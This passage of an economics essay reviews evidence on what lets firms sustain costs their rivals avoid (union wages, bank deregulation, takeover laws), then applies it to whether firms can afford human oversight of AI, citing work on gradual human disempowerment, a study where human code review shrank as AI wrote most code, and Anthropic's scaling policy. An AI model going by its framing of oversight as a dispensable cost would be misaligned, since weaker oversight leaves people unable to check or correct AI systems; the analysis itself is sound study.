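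Yurtoglu found that concentration raises the long-run profit level (p*) in Turkey, while Mueller found that it lowers p* in the United States. Both results concern the long-run level, so the distinction between that level and the speed of convergence does not explain why they disagree.

### Predictors that move together

Mueller's own regressions show how easily the sign on concentration can change. If a regression leaves out market share, the coefficient on concentration becomes

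b(concentration) + b(share) · d

where the two b's are the coefficients from the regression with both variables and d is the extra market share that goes with one extra point of concentration. For the simple version of p*, Mueller's coefficients were −0.224 for concentration and 1.190 for market share. Without market share, the coefficient on concentration was 0.080. Solving for d gives 0.26, and the best-fit version gives 0.25. In his sample, then, 10 more points of concentration go with about 2.5 more points of market share, which is enough to turn a negative coefficient into a positive one.

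Whether a study accounts for market share may explain why Mueller's result for concentration is negative while most of those that Capon and colleagues counted are positive. Many of the positive results came from studies of whole industries, which cannot include a single firm's market share. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner also list work by Ravenscraft, Martin and Maruyama in which concentration lowered profitability once the regression included market share.

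There is some evidence that controlling for market share does not generally lower the coefficient on concentration. In a second analysis, Capon and colleagues estimated how 895 published coefficients on concentration depended on the other variables in each regression. Including market share raised the coefficient slightly, but the difference was not significant. That analysis compares regressions on different firms, countries and years, whereas Mueller changed the variables and kept the firms the same. His comparison is therefore better evidence of what controlling for market share does, but only for his sample.

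Size and market share are also hard to separate. Capon and colleagues estimate that an extra point of market share went with about 0.6 points of extra profit in regressions that left out firm size, and about 0.2 points in those that included it. They advise special caution with the market share estimates, because studies that are alike in one respect are often alike in others. Still, the gap suggests that some of the benefit credited to market share comes from size, or from something else large firms have in common.

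In *Profitability and profit persistence in EU food retailing*, Hirsch, Lanter and Finger (2021) studied 12,786 food retailers in France, Spain and Sweden and found that profits were more persistent at leading competitors, such as members of the five chains with the highest sales. Those chains are both large and strong in their markets, so this comparison also cannot separate the effect of size from that of market strength. Finger, Hirsch and Lanter found in *Profitability of Firms in EU Food Retailing* that firm size and industry concentration both had positive effects on profit levels.

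Differences in control variables do not explain every reversal. Mueller found that market share raises p*, whereas Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner found that it lowers p*. Mueller's coefficient is positive whether or not the regression includes concentration, and adding firm size barely changes it. The negative estimate more likely comes from a measure of market share that partly captures diversification.

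### Samples of large survivors

Most of the American evidence comes from large companies that lasted for decades, and such a sample can hide an effect. Suppose p* averages 4 points among firms with large market shares and 0 among firms with small shares. Within each group, p* has a standard deviation of 5 points, and any firm with a p* below −5 disappears. About 96 percent of the first group and 84 percent of the second survive. The survivors' averages are 4.4 and 1.4, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3. The surviving firms with small shares disproportionately have some other advantage.

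This kind of selection weakens a relationship but does not reverse it here, so it better explains why a study would show no effect than why it would show the opposite effect.

Restricting a sample to large companies also leaves less variation in size, which helps explain why two results on λ differ. Gschwandtner followed 85 companies for fifty years, all of them among the 500 largest manufacturers at the start, and found no significant effect of size. Among European food producers ranging from tiny firms to very large ones, larger firms had more persistent profits in four of five countries.

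The French estimate implies that λ rises by about 0.04 for each unit of log assets, which is a 2.7-fold increase in assets. Suppose the same effect exists among 85 large survivors whose log assets have a standard deviation of 1 and whose estimated λs have a standard deviation of 0.25. The expected t-value would be only about 1.5, and a study would miss the effect about two times in three. The two results are therefore compatible, but the small sample matters as much as the restriction to survivors.

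Mundt and colleagues may have found a clear effect of size because they had six times as many companies as Gschwandtner, or because their model counts any firm with steady profits as slow to converge. Survival cannot explain the result, since their 522 American companies also survived throughout the period.

### Changes over time

Gschwandtner's four periods allow a direct test of whether the effects of characteristics changed. A coefficient that is significant in one period but not in another doesn't show a change, because the difference between the two estimates may be noise. For firm size, the coefficient was 0.34 in 1950–72 and −0.18 in 1980–99. The difference of 0.52 is about 2.5 times its standard error, so the change is probably real, but this result should be treated with some caution because these two periods have the most extreme estimates of the four. For market share, the difference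 between the same periods is only about as large as its standard error.

The difference in period can explain why studies found a positive effect of firm size after the war but none at the end of the century. Foreign competition is a plausible reason for the change. A large American company might have had little to fear from smaller domestic rivals, but its size protected it less against equally large companies from Japan or Germany.

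The American census figures on concentration also miss competition from abroad, because they cover only domestic output. If four firms produce 60 percent of domestic output and imports supply a quarter of the market, those firms hold at most 45 percent of the market. The same CR4 may therefore have indicated a weaker position in 1990 than in 1955.

The effect of industry growth seems to have reversed. Gschwandtner found that in 1960–80 profits persisted more in industries where the number of firms grew quickly, but in 1980–99 they persisted less. She attributes the first result to weaker pressure to cut prices and the second to more intense competition. Each explanation is reasonable, but together they could account for either a positive or a negative effect, so they are of little use for predicting the effect in a new period.

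Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner found that concentration had a strong positive effect on λ for 1950–99, while Gschwandtner's equations with both firm and industry characteristics show no significant effect in any of four periods that cover the same years in the same country. Period therefore does not explain the conflict, and method is the more likely cause, since the single regression can mistake lasting differences between firms for slow convergence. Method is also the only available explanation for the conflicting results on sales growth, which lowers λ in one regression by Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner and raises it in another on the same companies and years.

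### From lasting profit to size and market share

Lasting profits can make a firm large, so even if all the studies agreed, their regressions would not show that market share or size makes profits last.

Suppose a firm earns 16 percent on its assets, its competitors earn 6 percent, and all of them reinvest 60 percent of their profits. The firm's assets then grow by 9.6 percent a year and its competitors' by 3.6 percent. If sales grow in line with assets, a firm that starts with 10 percent of the market has about 26 percent after twenty years. A regression that uses final market shares would show that larger firms are more profitable, even though market share has no effect on profit in this example.

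The same process can create a link between size and λ. A firm that starts 10 points above the norm earns a total excess of 20 percent of one year's assets if λ is 0.5 and 50 percent if λ is 0.8. Reinvesting 60 percent of this excess adds 12 percent to its assets in the first case and 30 percent in the second. Slow convergence therefore makes firms that begin with high profits larger, but it has the opposite effect on firms that begin with low profits. The overall relationship depends on the mix of firms in the sample, and samples of successful survivors are likely to contain more that began with high profits.

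Measuring market share at the start of the period would rule out growth during the period as the explanation, but an older advantage could still have produced both the large share and the later profits. In Maury's study, for example, past performance and a sustained market share came before the persistent profits they predicted, but a secret process or a trusted brand could explain all three.

A better test would use an event that changed a firm's market share for reasons unrelated to its profits, such as a court-ordered break-up. None of the regressions in the table uses one. Capon and colleagues found no controlled experiments among their 320 studies and too little work that followed organisations over time, which they say limits what anyone can conclude about causes. They tell managers that a high market share helps, but that the evidence does not clearly show whether trying to gain share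 is a good idea.

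## Costs that some firms carry and their rivals avoid

A firm protected by weak competition should be able to keep paying for things that its rivals do without. Economists have looked for such costs in wages, hiring, overheads and social programmes. Several of them used an outside event that made competition stronger or weaker, such as a new law or a tariff cut. The regressions on profit rates lacked such an event.

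The test works only for costs that rivals can avoid, since firms can pass on a cost that their whole industry bears. It also matters whether the cost continues because managers want it, because they neglect to remove it, or because workers impose it on them.

### Union wages and the profits that pay for them

Unions usually raise wages above what non-union competitors pay. In *Labor Unions and the Economic Performance of Firms*, the labour economist Barry Hirsch (1991) examined which profits the higher wages come out of. (A different Hirsch compared studies of persistent profits.) He surveyed listed American manufacturers about the share of their workers who had a union contract in 1977, and matched the answers to company data for 1968–1980. His main regressions use more than 6,200 yearly observations. He had complete data for 572 firms in 1976, the best-covered year.

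Tobin's q, the ratio of market value to the replacement cost of assets, averaged 2.34 at firms without unions and 0.88 at firms where unions covered at least 60 percent of workers. Much of that gap reflects other differences between the firms. With controls for industry, size, growth, research and other characteristics, a firm with 42 percent coverage, the average among unionised firms, had a q about 20 percent lower than a non-union firm and a return on capital about 14 percent lower.

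A union can claim part of a firm's monopoly profit and part of the ordinary return on its past investment. Suppose a machine costs $10 million, lasts ten years and brings in $1.5 million a year after running costs. Ignoring interest, the firm needs $1 million a year to recover the price. But once the firm has bought the machine and cannot resell it, it will keep using the machine as long as it brings in more than it costs to run. If a union took $1.2 million a year, the firm would still run the machine but would not replace it. Economists call such returns quasi-rents, and they exist even in competitive industries.

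Hirsch let the effect of each characteristic on q vary with union coverage to find out which profits unions took. If unions take part of the profit that a characteristic produces, that characteristic should add less to the value of a unionised firm. The table applies his coefficients to a firm without a union and to one with 42 percent coverage. The research stock is the accumulated value of past R&D.

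| Change | Effect on q, no union | Effect on q, 42% coverage | t-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research stock higher by 10% of sales | +6.9% | −4.3% | 7.7 |
| Industry growth higher by 1 point a year | +1.9% | +1.1% | 4.1 |
| Twice the capital per worker | −0.8% | −4.4% | 2.7 |
| Twice the number of workers | +2.0% | +2.1% | 0.1 |
| Concentration (CR4) higher by 10 points | +1.6% | +4.5% | 3.9 |

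Research, industry growth and capital all added less value at unionised firms, which is consistent with unions taking part of the returns. The estimated effect of research on value at these firms was negative, which is implausible because a firm in that position would do better to stop its research. But Connolly, Hirsch and Hirschey (1986), in *Union Rent Seeking, Intangible Capital, and Market Value of the Firm*, also found that unions reduce the returns to R&D, and that unionised firms do less of it. Limited foreign competition was associated with higher current earnings at non-union firms but not at highly unionised ones, so unions probably took some of those profits too.

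### Why this counts against concentration

Concentration added more to the value of unionised firms than to that of other firms, the opposite of what we would expect if monopoly profits in concentrated industries paid for union wages. When the four-firm concentration ratio rises from 20 to 60 percent, the gap in Tobin's q between a non-union firm and one with average union coverage narrows by about 11 percentage points, more than half of the average gap. Unions therefore reduce firms' value most in competitive industries, where a cost difference between rivals should be hardest to sustain.

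A narrower gap could also mean that unionised firms in concentrated industries passed their higher wages on to customers. Hirsch instead points to evidence that the union wage premium is, if anything, smaller in such industries, which would mean these firms had less extra cost to bear. To pass the cost on, a firm would also need its rivals to have similar costs or to raise their prices for some other reason.

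The result on concentration is less certain than its t-value suggests, because the regression counts each firm up to thirteen times even though a firm's circumstances change little from year to year. When Hirsch corrected for this in his basic equation, the t-value for union coverage fell from 15.9 to 3.4 and the estimated loss in q fell by a third, to about 13 percent. He did not report the same correction for concentration. With return on capital as the measure, the difference by concentration has a t-value of only 1.9, but its sign is still the opposite of what the monopoly explanation predicts.

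Earlier studies disagreed about where unions reduce profits. Richard Freeman, Michael Salinger and Thomas Karier each concluded that they do so mainly in concentrated industries. Kim Clark found this effect only at businesses with low market shares, while Hirsch and Robert Connolly thought that a large market share was one of the more likely sources of union gains. Hirsch's 1991 data measure union coverage at each firm, which is an advantage over studies that used industry averages, but they can't settle the disagreement because they don't include market shares.

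### How long firms carried the cost of unions

The profit gap between union and non-union firms showed no clear trend over the thirteen years, so this cost disadvantage lasted much longer than most abnormal profits do. Unionised companies responded by investing less in equipment and research, and many built new capacity without unions. Among the 452 companies that reported union coverage for both 1977 and 1987, average coverage fell from 30.5 to 25.0 percent. At that rate, it would take about 35 years to halve.

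Hirsch partly attributes the decline of American unions to the delayed effect of lower profits. This fits the machine example, where the cost lasts as long as the old investment. The figures leave out firms that closed, so they may understate the damage the cost did.

Unions also tend to organise firms with profits to share, which would make their measured effect too small. When Hirsch tried to correct for this, the estimated loss in q grew, although he had little confidence in the correction. In a separate check on 149 companies with coverage data for both 1972 and 1977, changes in coverage had almost no relationship with changes in profitability. Hirsch blames errors in the coverage data, which are especially harmful when a study compares changes. That is reasonable, but unionised firms may instead have been less profitable for some other, lasting reason.

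### Banks before and after deregulation

Bank regulation is a clearer case of protection because the law kept rivals out. Until the 1970s, only twelve American states let banks open branches freely statewide. Other states gradually lifted their restrictions over the next 25 years. Black and Strahan (2001), in *The Division of Spoils*, used these changes to test whether protected banks had shared their profits with employees, and whether men had received a larger share than women.

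*Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* (Black, 1999) explains the design. It compares the change in bank workers' wages after deregulation with the change in other workers' wages in the same state, then subtracts the same difference for states that had not deregulated. Suppose bank wages rise by 2 percent and other wages by 6 percent in a state that deregulates, while both rise by 5 percent elsewhere. The estimated effect is then −4 percent, even though bank workers earn more than before. The comparison matters because average inflation-adjusted bank pay rose from about $30,000 to $40,000 between 1976 and 1996.

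After deregulation, wages fell by about 12 percent for male bank employees and 3 percent for female ones. If the lower wages are what banks had to pay under competition, protected banks had overpaid men by about 14 percent and women by about 3 percent. Women's share of managerial jobs rose by about 4 percentage points, or a tenth of its average. Banks' share of employment did not fall significantly, so a general drop in demand for bank workers is unlikely to explain the results.

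The economist Gary Becker predicted in 1957 that protected employers could afford to favour some workers over others. In his theory, an employer with a "taste for discrimination" knowingly gives up profit by hiring men when equally skilled women would cost less. The rise in women managers supports this explanation, since banks interested only in profit would have promoted these women earlier. But the wage figures alone do not show what managers wanted. Men may have held the jobs with the most bargaining power, or managers may have avoided arguments over pay because the bank could afford to.

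*The Benefits of Branching Deregulation* describes how competition can remove a cost even if no manager cuts it. After states allowed more branching, operating costs and loan losses fell sharply, largely because better banks grew and took business from worse ones. The earlier restrictions had limited how large a well-run bank could grow, which protected high-cost banks from more efficient rivals as well as from new entrants.

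Neither analysis shows how quickly any one bank lost its extra costs. Deregulation also does not always lower pay. After a 1994 federal law opened the way for branching across state lines, wages in finance rose relative to other industries, and the banks that could now expand became more efficient. The wage effect of the earlier reforms is therefore good evidence about protected local banks, but it does not establish a general rule about competition and pay.

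### Imports and the pay gap in concentrated industries

The evidence that concentration shields firms from competitive pressure is stronger for pay discrimination than for unions. Black and Elizabeth Brainerd compared the effect of rising imports in concentrated American manufacturing industries, where CR4 was at least 40 percent, with their effect in less concentrated ones. Becker's theory implies that firms in competitive industries could not afford to discriminate even before imports rose, so imports should reduce discrimination mainly in the concentrated group.

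Black and Brainerd studied full-time workers from 1977 to 1994 and measured the part of the gender pay gap that education, age and race do not explain. When the import share rose by 10 percentage points, this gap shrank by about 6.6 percent more in concentrated industries than in competitive ones. The average rise in imports in concentrated industries explains about a quarter of the total decline in the gap across manufacturing. Women's share of management also rose more in concentrated industries that faced imports. The result did not change when Black and Brainerd controlled for the decline of unions, which could have produced a similar pattern because men were more likely to be union members.

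Imports also lowered women's relative wages in other ways, probably because women held more of the low-skilled jobs that imports threaten. The overall effect of trade on their relative pay was negative. The evidence for discrimination therefore depends on comparing the two groups of industries and assuming that those other effects were equally strong in both.

Black cites two further studies that fit Becker's theory. Orley Ashenfelter and Timothy Hannan found that women made up a smaller share of employees at banks in more concentrated local markets in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Judith Hellerstein and colleagues found that among firms with market power, those that employed more women earned higher profits, which suggests that avoiding women reduced profits.

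Unions and discriminating employers may need different kinds of protection from competition. A union can take part of the return on any investment that the firm can't easily move, whether or not the industry is concentrated. An employer who prefers to hire men has to pay for that preference out of profits that stronger competition would remove. Low imports, which domestic concentration figures don't measure, seem to have mattered in both cases.

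### Takeover laws and the quiet life

Competition for customers is not the only pressure on managers. If high costs depress a company's share price, an outside buyer can take it over and replace them. In the 1980s and early 1990s, many American states passed business combination laws, which made hostile takeovers harder. Giroud and Mueller (2010), in *Does corporate governance matter in competitive industries?*, compared how companies performed before and after these laws. (This is Holger Mueller, not Dennis Mueller.)

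Operating performance fell significantly in non-competitive industries but did not change significantly in competitive ones. Input costs, wages and overheads rose only in non-competitive industries. Giroud and Mueller interpret this as managers seeking a "quiet life" by avoiding the effort and conflict of bargaining with suppliers, resisting wage demands and cutting overheads. Managers who wanted to build larger companies would have spent the money on expansion instead.

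The study shows that weak competition and weak pressure from investors raised costs in combination. The threat of a takeover had kept some costs down in non-competitive industries until these laws weakened it, while in competitive industries, competition from rivals apparently kept costs down even afterward. A concentrated industry can therefore leave room for extra costs, but its firms may not carry them if their owners won't allow it. Because the laws did not change competition for customers, the study does not show what happens when an industry becomes more concentrated.

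Competitive industries may also differ from others in ways that affect how a company responds to a takeover law, such as the age of its products. Performance fell after the laws, but comparing averages before and after does not show how long any one firm's extra costs lasted.

### When the cost also attracts customers

Voluntary social spending, such as childcare for employees, safer products and donations to charity, is closer to a cost that managers choose openly. Stronger competition should reduce this spending if it is only a cost. But it may also win customers and keep good employees, which would give a firm facing strong competition a reason to spend more.

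Flammer (2015), in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, tested this with 34 large cuts in American import tariffs from 1992 onwards. The cuts lowered these tariffs from an average of 2.6 percent of import value to 1.3 percent. She matched 254 affected manufacturers to 254 others similar in size, profitability, debt and past social performance. She measured social performance by a rating firm's count of each company's social and environmental strengths.

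Companies had 1.75 strengths on average before the cuts. Over the next three years, affected companies gained 0.3 to 0.4 more than the matched companies did, an increase of 18 to 23 percent. The difference was clear from the second year and lasted until at least the fifth. It was 0.56 strengths at companies that sell to consumers and 0.25 at other companies. More than four-fifths of the overall increase was in programmes for employees and customers, and almost none was in programmes for society at large.

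This pattern suggests that firms increased the kinds of social spending likely to help them compete. However, the ratings count strengths rather than measure spending, so a cheap programme could raise the score as much as an expensive one. Flammer also has no direct evidence that the extra programmes raised profits. She argues that firms under greater pressure would not have added them if they were wasteful, but this assumes that competition makes firms efficient, which is part of what such a study should test.

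Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. Flammer cites Fernández-Kranz and Santaló (2010), who found that firms in less concentrated industries did more for society. This correlation may not be causal, since managers who care about the long term may prefer certain industries. *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2020), which covers 48 countries between 2002 and 2015, reports that stricter competition laws increased firms' social activities, especially at firms that had more market power beforehand. In countries where social norms favoured such activities more than in the median country, the effect was about twice as large as in the full sample.

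Social norms may help explain why the Chinese evidence differs. *Does Market Competition Dampen Environmental Performance?* found that Chinese firms facing more competition had worse environmental performance, and concluded that they could not escape competition by being greener than their rivals. Its subject is narrower than that of Flammer's study, where environmental programmes also grew less than those for employees and customers. If customers do not reward a programme, it is an ordinary cost, and competition gives firms a reason to cut it.

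### Which costs survived, and who chose them

The table lists the evidence by characteristic. It leaves out social spending because most of the evidence suggests that firms spent more when competition increased.

| Characteristic | Did an avoidable cost survive with it? | Why the cost continued |
|---|---|---|
| Entry barriers | Yes. Protected banks paid more than necessary, especially to men | Partly managers' choice, if Becker's explanation is right; perhaps also bargaining or neglect |
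| Concentration | Mixed. Yes for the gender pay gap while imports were low, and for overheads once takeovers became harder; no for union wages | Choice for the pay gap, neglect for overheads |
| Market share | Unclear. Earlier studies of unions conflict | Unions imposed the cost |
| R&D intensity | Yes, but unionised firms did less research | Unions imposed the cost |
| Firm size | No sign that larger firms bore union costs more easily | Unions imposed the cost |
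| Advertising intensity and diversification | Not tested | – |

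## Which characteristics would protect a firm that pays for human oversight

Some firms paid union wages or inflated salaries for years while their rivals did not. Firms may find it harder to keep human control of AI systems. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system tries to seize power. In the economy, the main cause would be competition. As AI systems make better and faster business decisions, firms that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind firms that hand over control, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist this pressure to be displaced eventually.

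They also give two reasons to expect oversight to become more expensive. Employers pay taxes and follow safety and wage rules for human workers but not for AI systems, which makes a human reviewer costly compared with the system under review. People also have less reason to learn a task they expect AI to take over, so fewer may be able to check the AI's work later.

All of this is a prediction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, the advantage of removing people might stop growing. The prediction also requires competition to remove any profit that could pay for oversight, and firms differ greatly in how much profit they lose to competition.

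### Why the level of profit matters more than its speed

Take a firm that earns 10 points above the norm and pays 2 points a year for oversight that its rivals do without. Before this cost, its excess profit after t years is

excess(t) = p* + (10 − p*) · λᵗ

The firm can pay for oversight out of current profit as long as the excess is at least 2 points. If p* is zero, it can do so for ln 0.2 / ln λ years. The table also includes a cheaper and a more expensive form of oversight.

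| Yearly cost of oversight | λ = 0.5, p* = 0 | λ = 0.8, p* = 0 | λ = 0.5, p* = 3 | λ = 0.8, p* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3.3 years | 10.3 years | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |
| 2 points | 2.3 years | 7.2 years | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |
| 4 points | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 2.8 years | 8.7 years |

Slow convergence delays when a firm can no longer pay for human oversight. The firm can keep paying indefinitely only if its long-run profit rate stays above the cost of that oversight, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about the long run.

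The postponement is also short at realistic speeds of convergence. With the mean λ of 0.35 that Gschwandtner and Hauser found, the firm can pay for oversight for a year and a half. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner associated 40 extra points of concentration with an increase of 0.2 in λ. An increase of that size, from 0.4 to 0.6, would extend the period from 1.8 to 3.2 years.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

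- No new shocks arrive, and the cost stays at 2 points. If it grew by 10 percent a year, a firm with a p* of 3 and a λ of 0.5 could pay for only about five years.
- The firm needs to earn the norm to stay in business. But the norm may itself include some monopoly profit. If the average firm earns 8 percent, Mueller's two estimates put the competitive rate 0.4 or 1.8 points lower, so even a typical firm might have some room.
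- The firm pays out of the current year's profit. If it saved its whole excess, ignoring interest, it could pay for 10 years with a λ of 0.5 and for 25 years with a λ of 0.8, even with a p* of zero. Its owners would have to leave the money in the firm.
- Oversight changes neither λ nor p* in any other way.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, and whether it holds depends on the kind of cost.

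### Expense, delay and lost output

Some oversight is an ordinary expense, such as a system that records what an AI does and lets staff shut it down, or the salary of a person who approves its decisions. Such an expense lowers profit only in the year the firm pays it.

Delay and lost output can do longer damage. A firm that releases a product late may lose customers to a rival, and some of those customers will still be gone the following year. Suppose oversight causes a new loss of 2 points every year, and a share λ of each loss carries over to the next. The total loss then approaches

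2 / (1 − λ)

This is 4 points when λ is 0.5 and 10 points when it is 0.8, so a p* of 3 covers neither. Slow convergence helps a firm pay an ordinary expense, but it makes this kind of damage worse. Wiberg describes the reverse for research, where yearly gains from new products build up before they fade.

A shutdown system costs about the same however much the AI does, but the cost of approving every decision rises with the number of decisions.

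### Entry barriers and concentration

Entry barriers keep out new firms that run on AI without human reviewers, but they don't stop established rivals from dismissing their own reviewers.

Entry barriers best protect a firm that pays for human oversight when they raise the whole industry's profits well above the norm and the firms inside do not compete those profits away. American banks were in roughly this position before deregulation, when they paid their employees more than they later had to. Suppose all firms in a protected industry pay 2 points for oversight and still earn 5 points above the norm. All but one then drop it, which raises their excess profit to 7. If they leave their prices alone, the firm that kept oversight still earns 5. If they cut prices until their savings are gone, its excess falls to 3, which is enough to survive. In an industry that started only 1 point above the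 norm, the same price cuts would leave the firm 1 point below it.

Mobility barriers are more useful because they protect a firm from its direct competitors. A rival's cost cuts matter less if the rival cannot copy the firm's product or reach its customers.

Exit barriers give weaker protection. A firm with specialised assets that it cannot resell may keep paying for oversight until those assets wear out, much as unionised manufacturers kept using machines they would not replace. But the oversight would end once the assets needed replacing.

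The evidence on concentration is conflicting. Concentrated industries kept a wider gender pay gap while imports were low, but unions reduced firms' value less in concentrated industries than in competitive ones. Concentration could also help in a way those studies did not test, because a firm may be willing to keep oversight if it can see its rivals doing the same, and a few rivals are easier to watch than many. A firm with a 90 percent chance of confirming that any one rival keeps its controls has a 73 percent chance of confirming it for all of three rivals, and a 35 percent chance for all of ten.

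### Market share and brands

Market share has the strongest evidence behind it, because Mueller linked it to the long-run profit rate (p*). If the average firm earns 8 percent on its assets, oversight that lowers a firm's return by 2 points costs it a quarter of the average profit rate. By Mueller's estimates, a firm would have a p* high enough to cover that cost if its market share were 13 to 21 points higher than a similar firm's. In an industry that spends 5 percent of its sales on advertising, 2 or 3 extra points of market share would be enough, though his equation probably exaggerates the effect there.

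These figures describe firms that already had large market shares, and a firm that bought share would not necessarily gain the profit associated with it. The protection would also shrink if oversight slowed the firm enough to lose customers, though this is less likely when customers rarely switch.

A brand can raise profits even if customers don't care about oversight, but it can raise them more if they do. If a firm's yearly sales equal its assets and customers will pay 2 percent more for a service that a person has checked, the higher price covers the whole 2 points. Customers have to know about the checking, though. A patient can see that a doctor has signed a diagnosis, but an app's user can't tell whether a person reviewed its code. In that case, the firm needs an outside auditor or a reputation that would be costly to lose.

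Oversight that customers value may survive strong competition. Flammer's study of tariff cuts offers some support for this, since most of the social programmes that firms added under pressure were for employees and customers. It offers no such support for oversight that mainly protects other people outside the firm.

### R&D

R&D can cover the cost of oversight if it produces something that rivals cannot copy for years. In that case, a three-month safety check before launch happens once and takes up a small part of the product's life.

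A firm that depends on a run of new products is less protected, because oversight can delay its launches. If yearly launches keep its profit 5 points above the norm on average, and oversight lengthens the interval between launches from 12 months to 15, the average falls to 4 points. The loss is larger if a rival uses the extra three months to launch first and takes most of the customers.

Most of the evidence on innovation, including Roberts's work on drug companies, suggests that innovators depend on a series of new products. An R&D-intensive firm may therefore have high profits and still be poorly able to tolerate delays from human oversight.

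### Size and diversification

A large firm can spread fixed costs over more assets. A monitoring system that costs $20 million a year equals 2 percent of assets at a firm with $1 billion, but only 0.02 percent at a firm with $100 billion. Size gives no such advantage in human review, because a bank with a hundred times as many loan applications needs roughly a hundred times as many reviewers, apart from what it saves through better training or organisation.

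Diversification gives a firm the means to pay for oversight, because one business can pay for another, but it does not make the firm more likely to do so. If half its assets earn 8 points above the norm and the other half earn 2 points below it because of oversight, the firm as a whole still earns 3 points above it. But its managers can see which half is lowering profits, and they can end the oversight or move money to the better business. A firm with only one business lacks that second option.

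### A cost for one firm or for every firm

A firm needs different protection if the law requires all its competitors to pay for oversight too. Suppose every firm in an industry earns the normal 8 percent and a new oversight rule cuts that to 6 percent. Some firms then leave or stop investing, output falls, and prices rise until the remaining firms earn 8 percent again, so customers end up paying for the oversight. If only one firm had adopted oversight, prices would hardly have moved and that firm would have stayed at 6 percent.

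A firm under such a rule can have a low p* of its own as long as it survives the adjustment, which may be slow if capital cannot easily leave the industry. The rule also has to cover the firm's main rivals. A firm that sells abroad, or competes with imports from countries without the rule, still has a cost that some competitors avoid. Even a rule that applies equally to every firm can hurt small firms more, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of their profits.

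Managers of AI companies also make this distinction. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, both suggested that no single AI company could slow down unless regulators acted.

### AI users: code review at one software company

The best measurements of what happens to human review under heavy AI use come from a single firm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

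The company roughly reached the goal after ten months. By then, AI was writing about 90 percent of pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of all pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
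| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated review by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

These shares imply that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many, but output grew faster than both. To comment on the same share of pull requests as before, people would have had to comment on nearly twice as many as they did.

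The cost of having people review all output grows with that output, and takes a larger share of the budget as AI improves. Suppose engineers spend 90 hours writing 100 changes and 10 hours reviewing them. If AI lets them write 200 changes in the same 90 hours, full review takes 20 hours, and its share of their time rises from 10 to 18 percent. At ten times the original output, review takes 100 hours, or 53 percent of their time. A rival that skipped review would then need less than half the labour for the same output. A fixed p* cannot cover this growing cost forever, so Kulveit and colleagues' prediction is most plausible for this kind of oversight.

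Human review also took time. Pull requests written by AI took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to completion than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Late in the period, the company began to let AI approve some changes by itself.

The study does not show that the company gave up anything valuable. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat, and so did follow-up fixes. If many of the reviews it dropped had been a formality, ending them was a sensible saving. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, security incidents and problems that make code harder to maintain.

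The study also does not show that competitors forced the change. The pressure came from management's own target. The company had unusually favourable conditions for AI, including no limit on spending for the tools, so He and colleagues treat the gain in output as an upper bound for other firms. Their study concerns engineering work rather than profits, so it shows how oversight becomes more expensive, but not which characteristics would help a firm pay for it.

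### AI developers: short leads and close followers

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models need people to check what their systems do during training and to stop them if necessary. The main drawback of this oversight is often delay.

The best model soon loses its lead. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into an index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and a model typically holds it for about seven weeks, less than half the time a four-month safety check would take.

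These figures are for individual models, and a developer sometimes overtakes its own model, so a company's lead can last longer than seven weeks. Profits may also outlast a technical lead, because a customer that has built its work around one model may not switch every time another scores higher.

Entry barriers also seem weak. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (Edwards and Emberson, May 2026) reported that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, with or without the developer's controls. The true gap may be wider, because *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two. Even so, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues consider the newest open models capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026).

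The enormous cost of computing power should keep most newcomers from competing to build the best model. But it does not protect the few companies already competing from one another, and a company that pauses loses ground mainly to those rivals.

### A policy that depends on the lead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties the company's willingness to delay a model to its lead over competitors. Under version 3.0, which took effect in February, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". When leads are as short as those in Epoch AI's index, a company may rarely hold a significant one for long.

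The policy's second condition doesn't require Anthropic to have a lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such a safety argument, it will delay until it can match them. In that case, everyone bears the cost. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily a delay, when a competitor has adopted safety measures that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost.

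Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause whatever its rivals did. Anthropic says it changed this because, if one careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also identifies this collective action problem as the company's main reason. However, the old pledge was less binding than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author pushed for the change, notes that Anthropic could always revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

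In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that under the new policy it remains free to pause on its own whenever it sees fit. The July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains an appendix on competitors.

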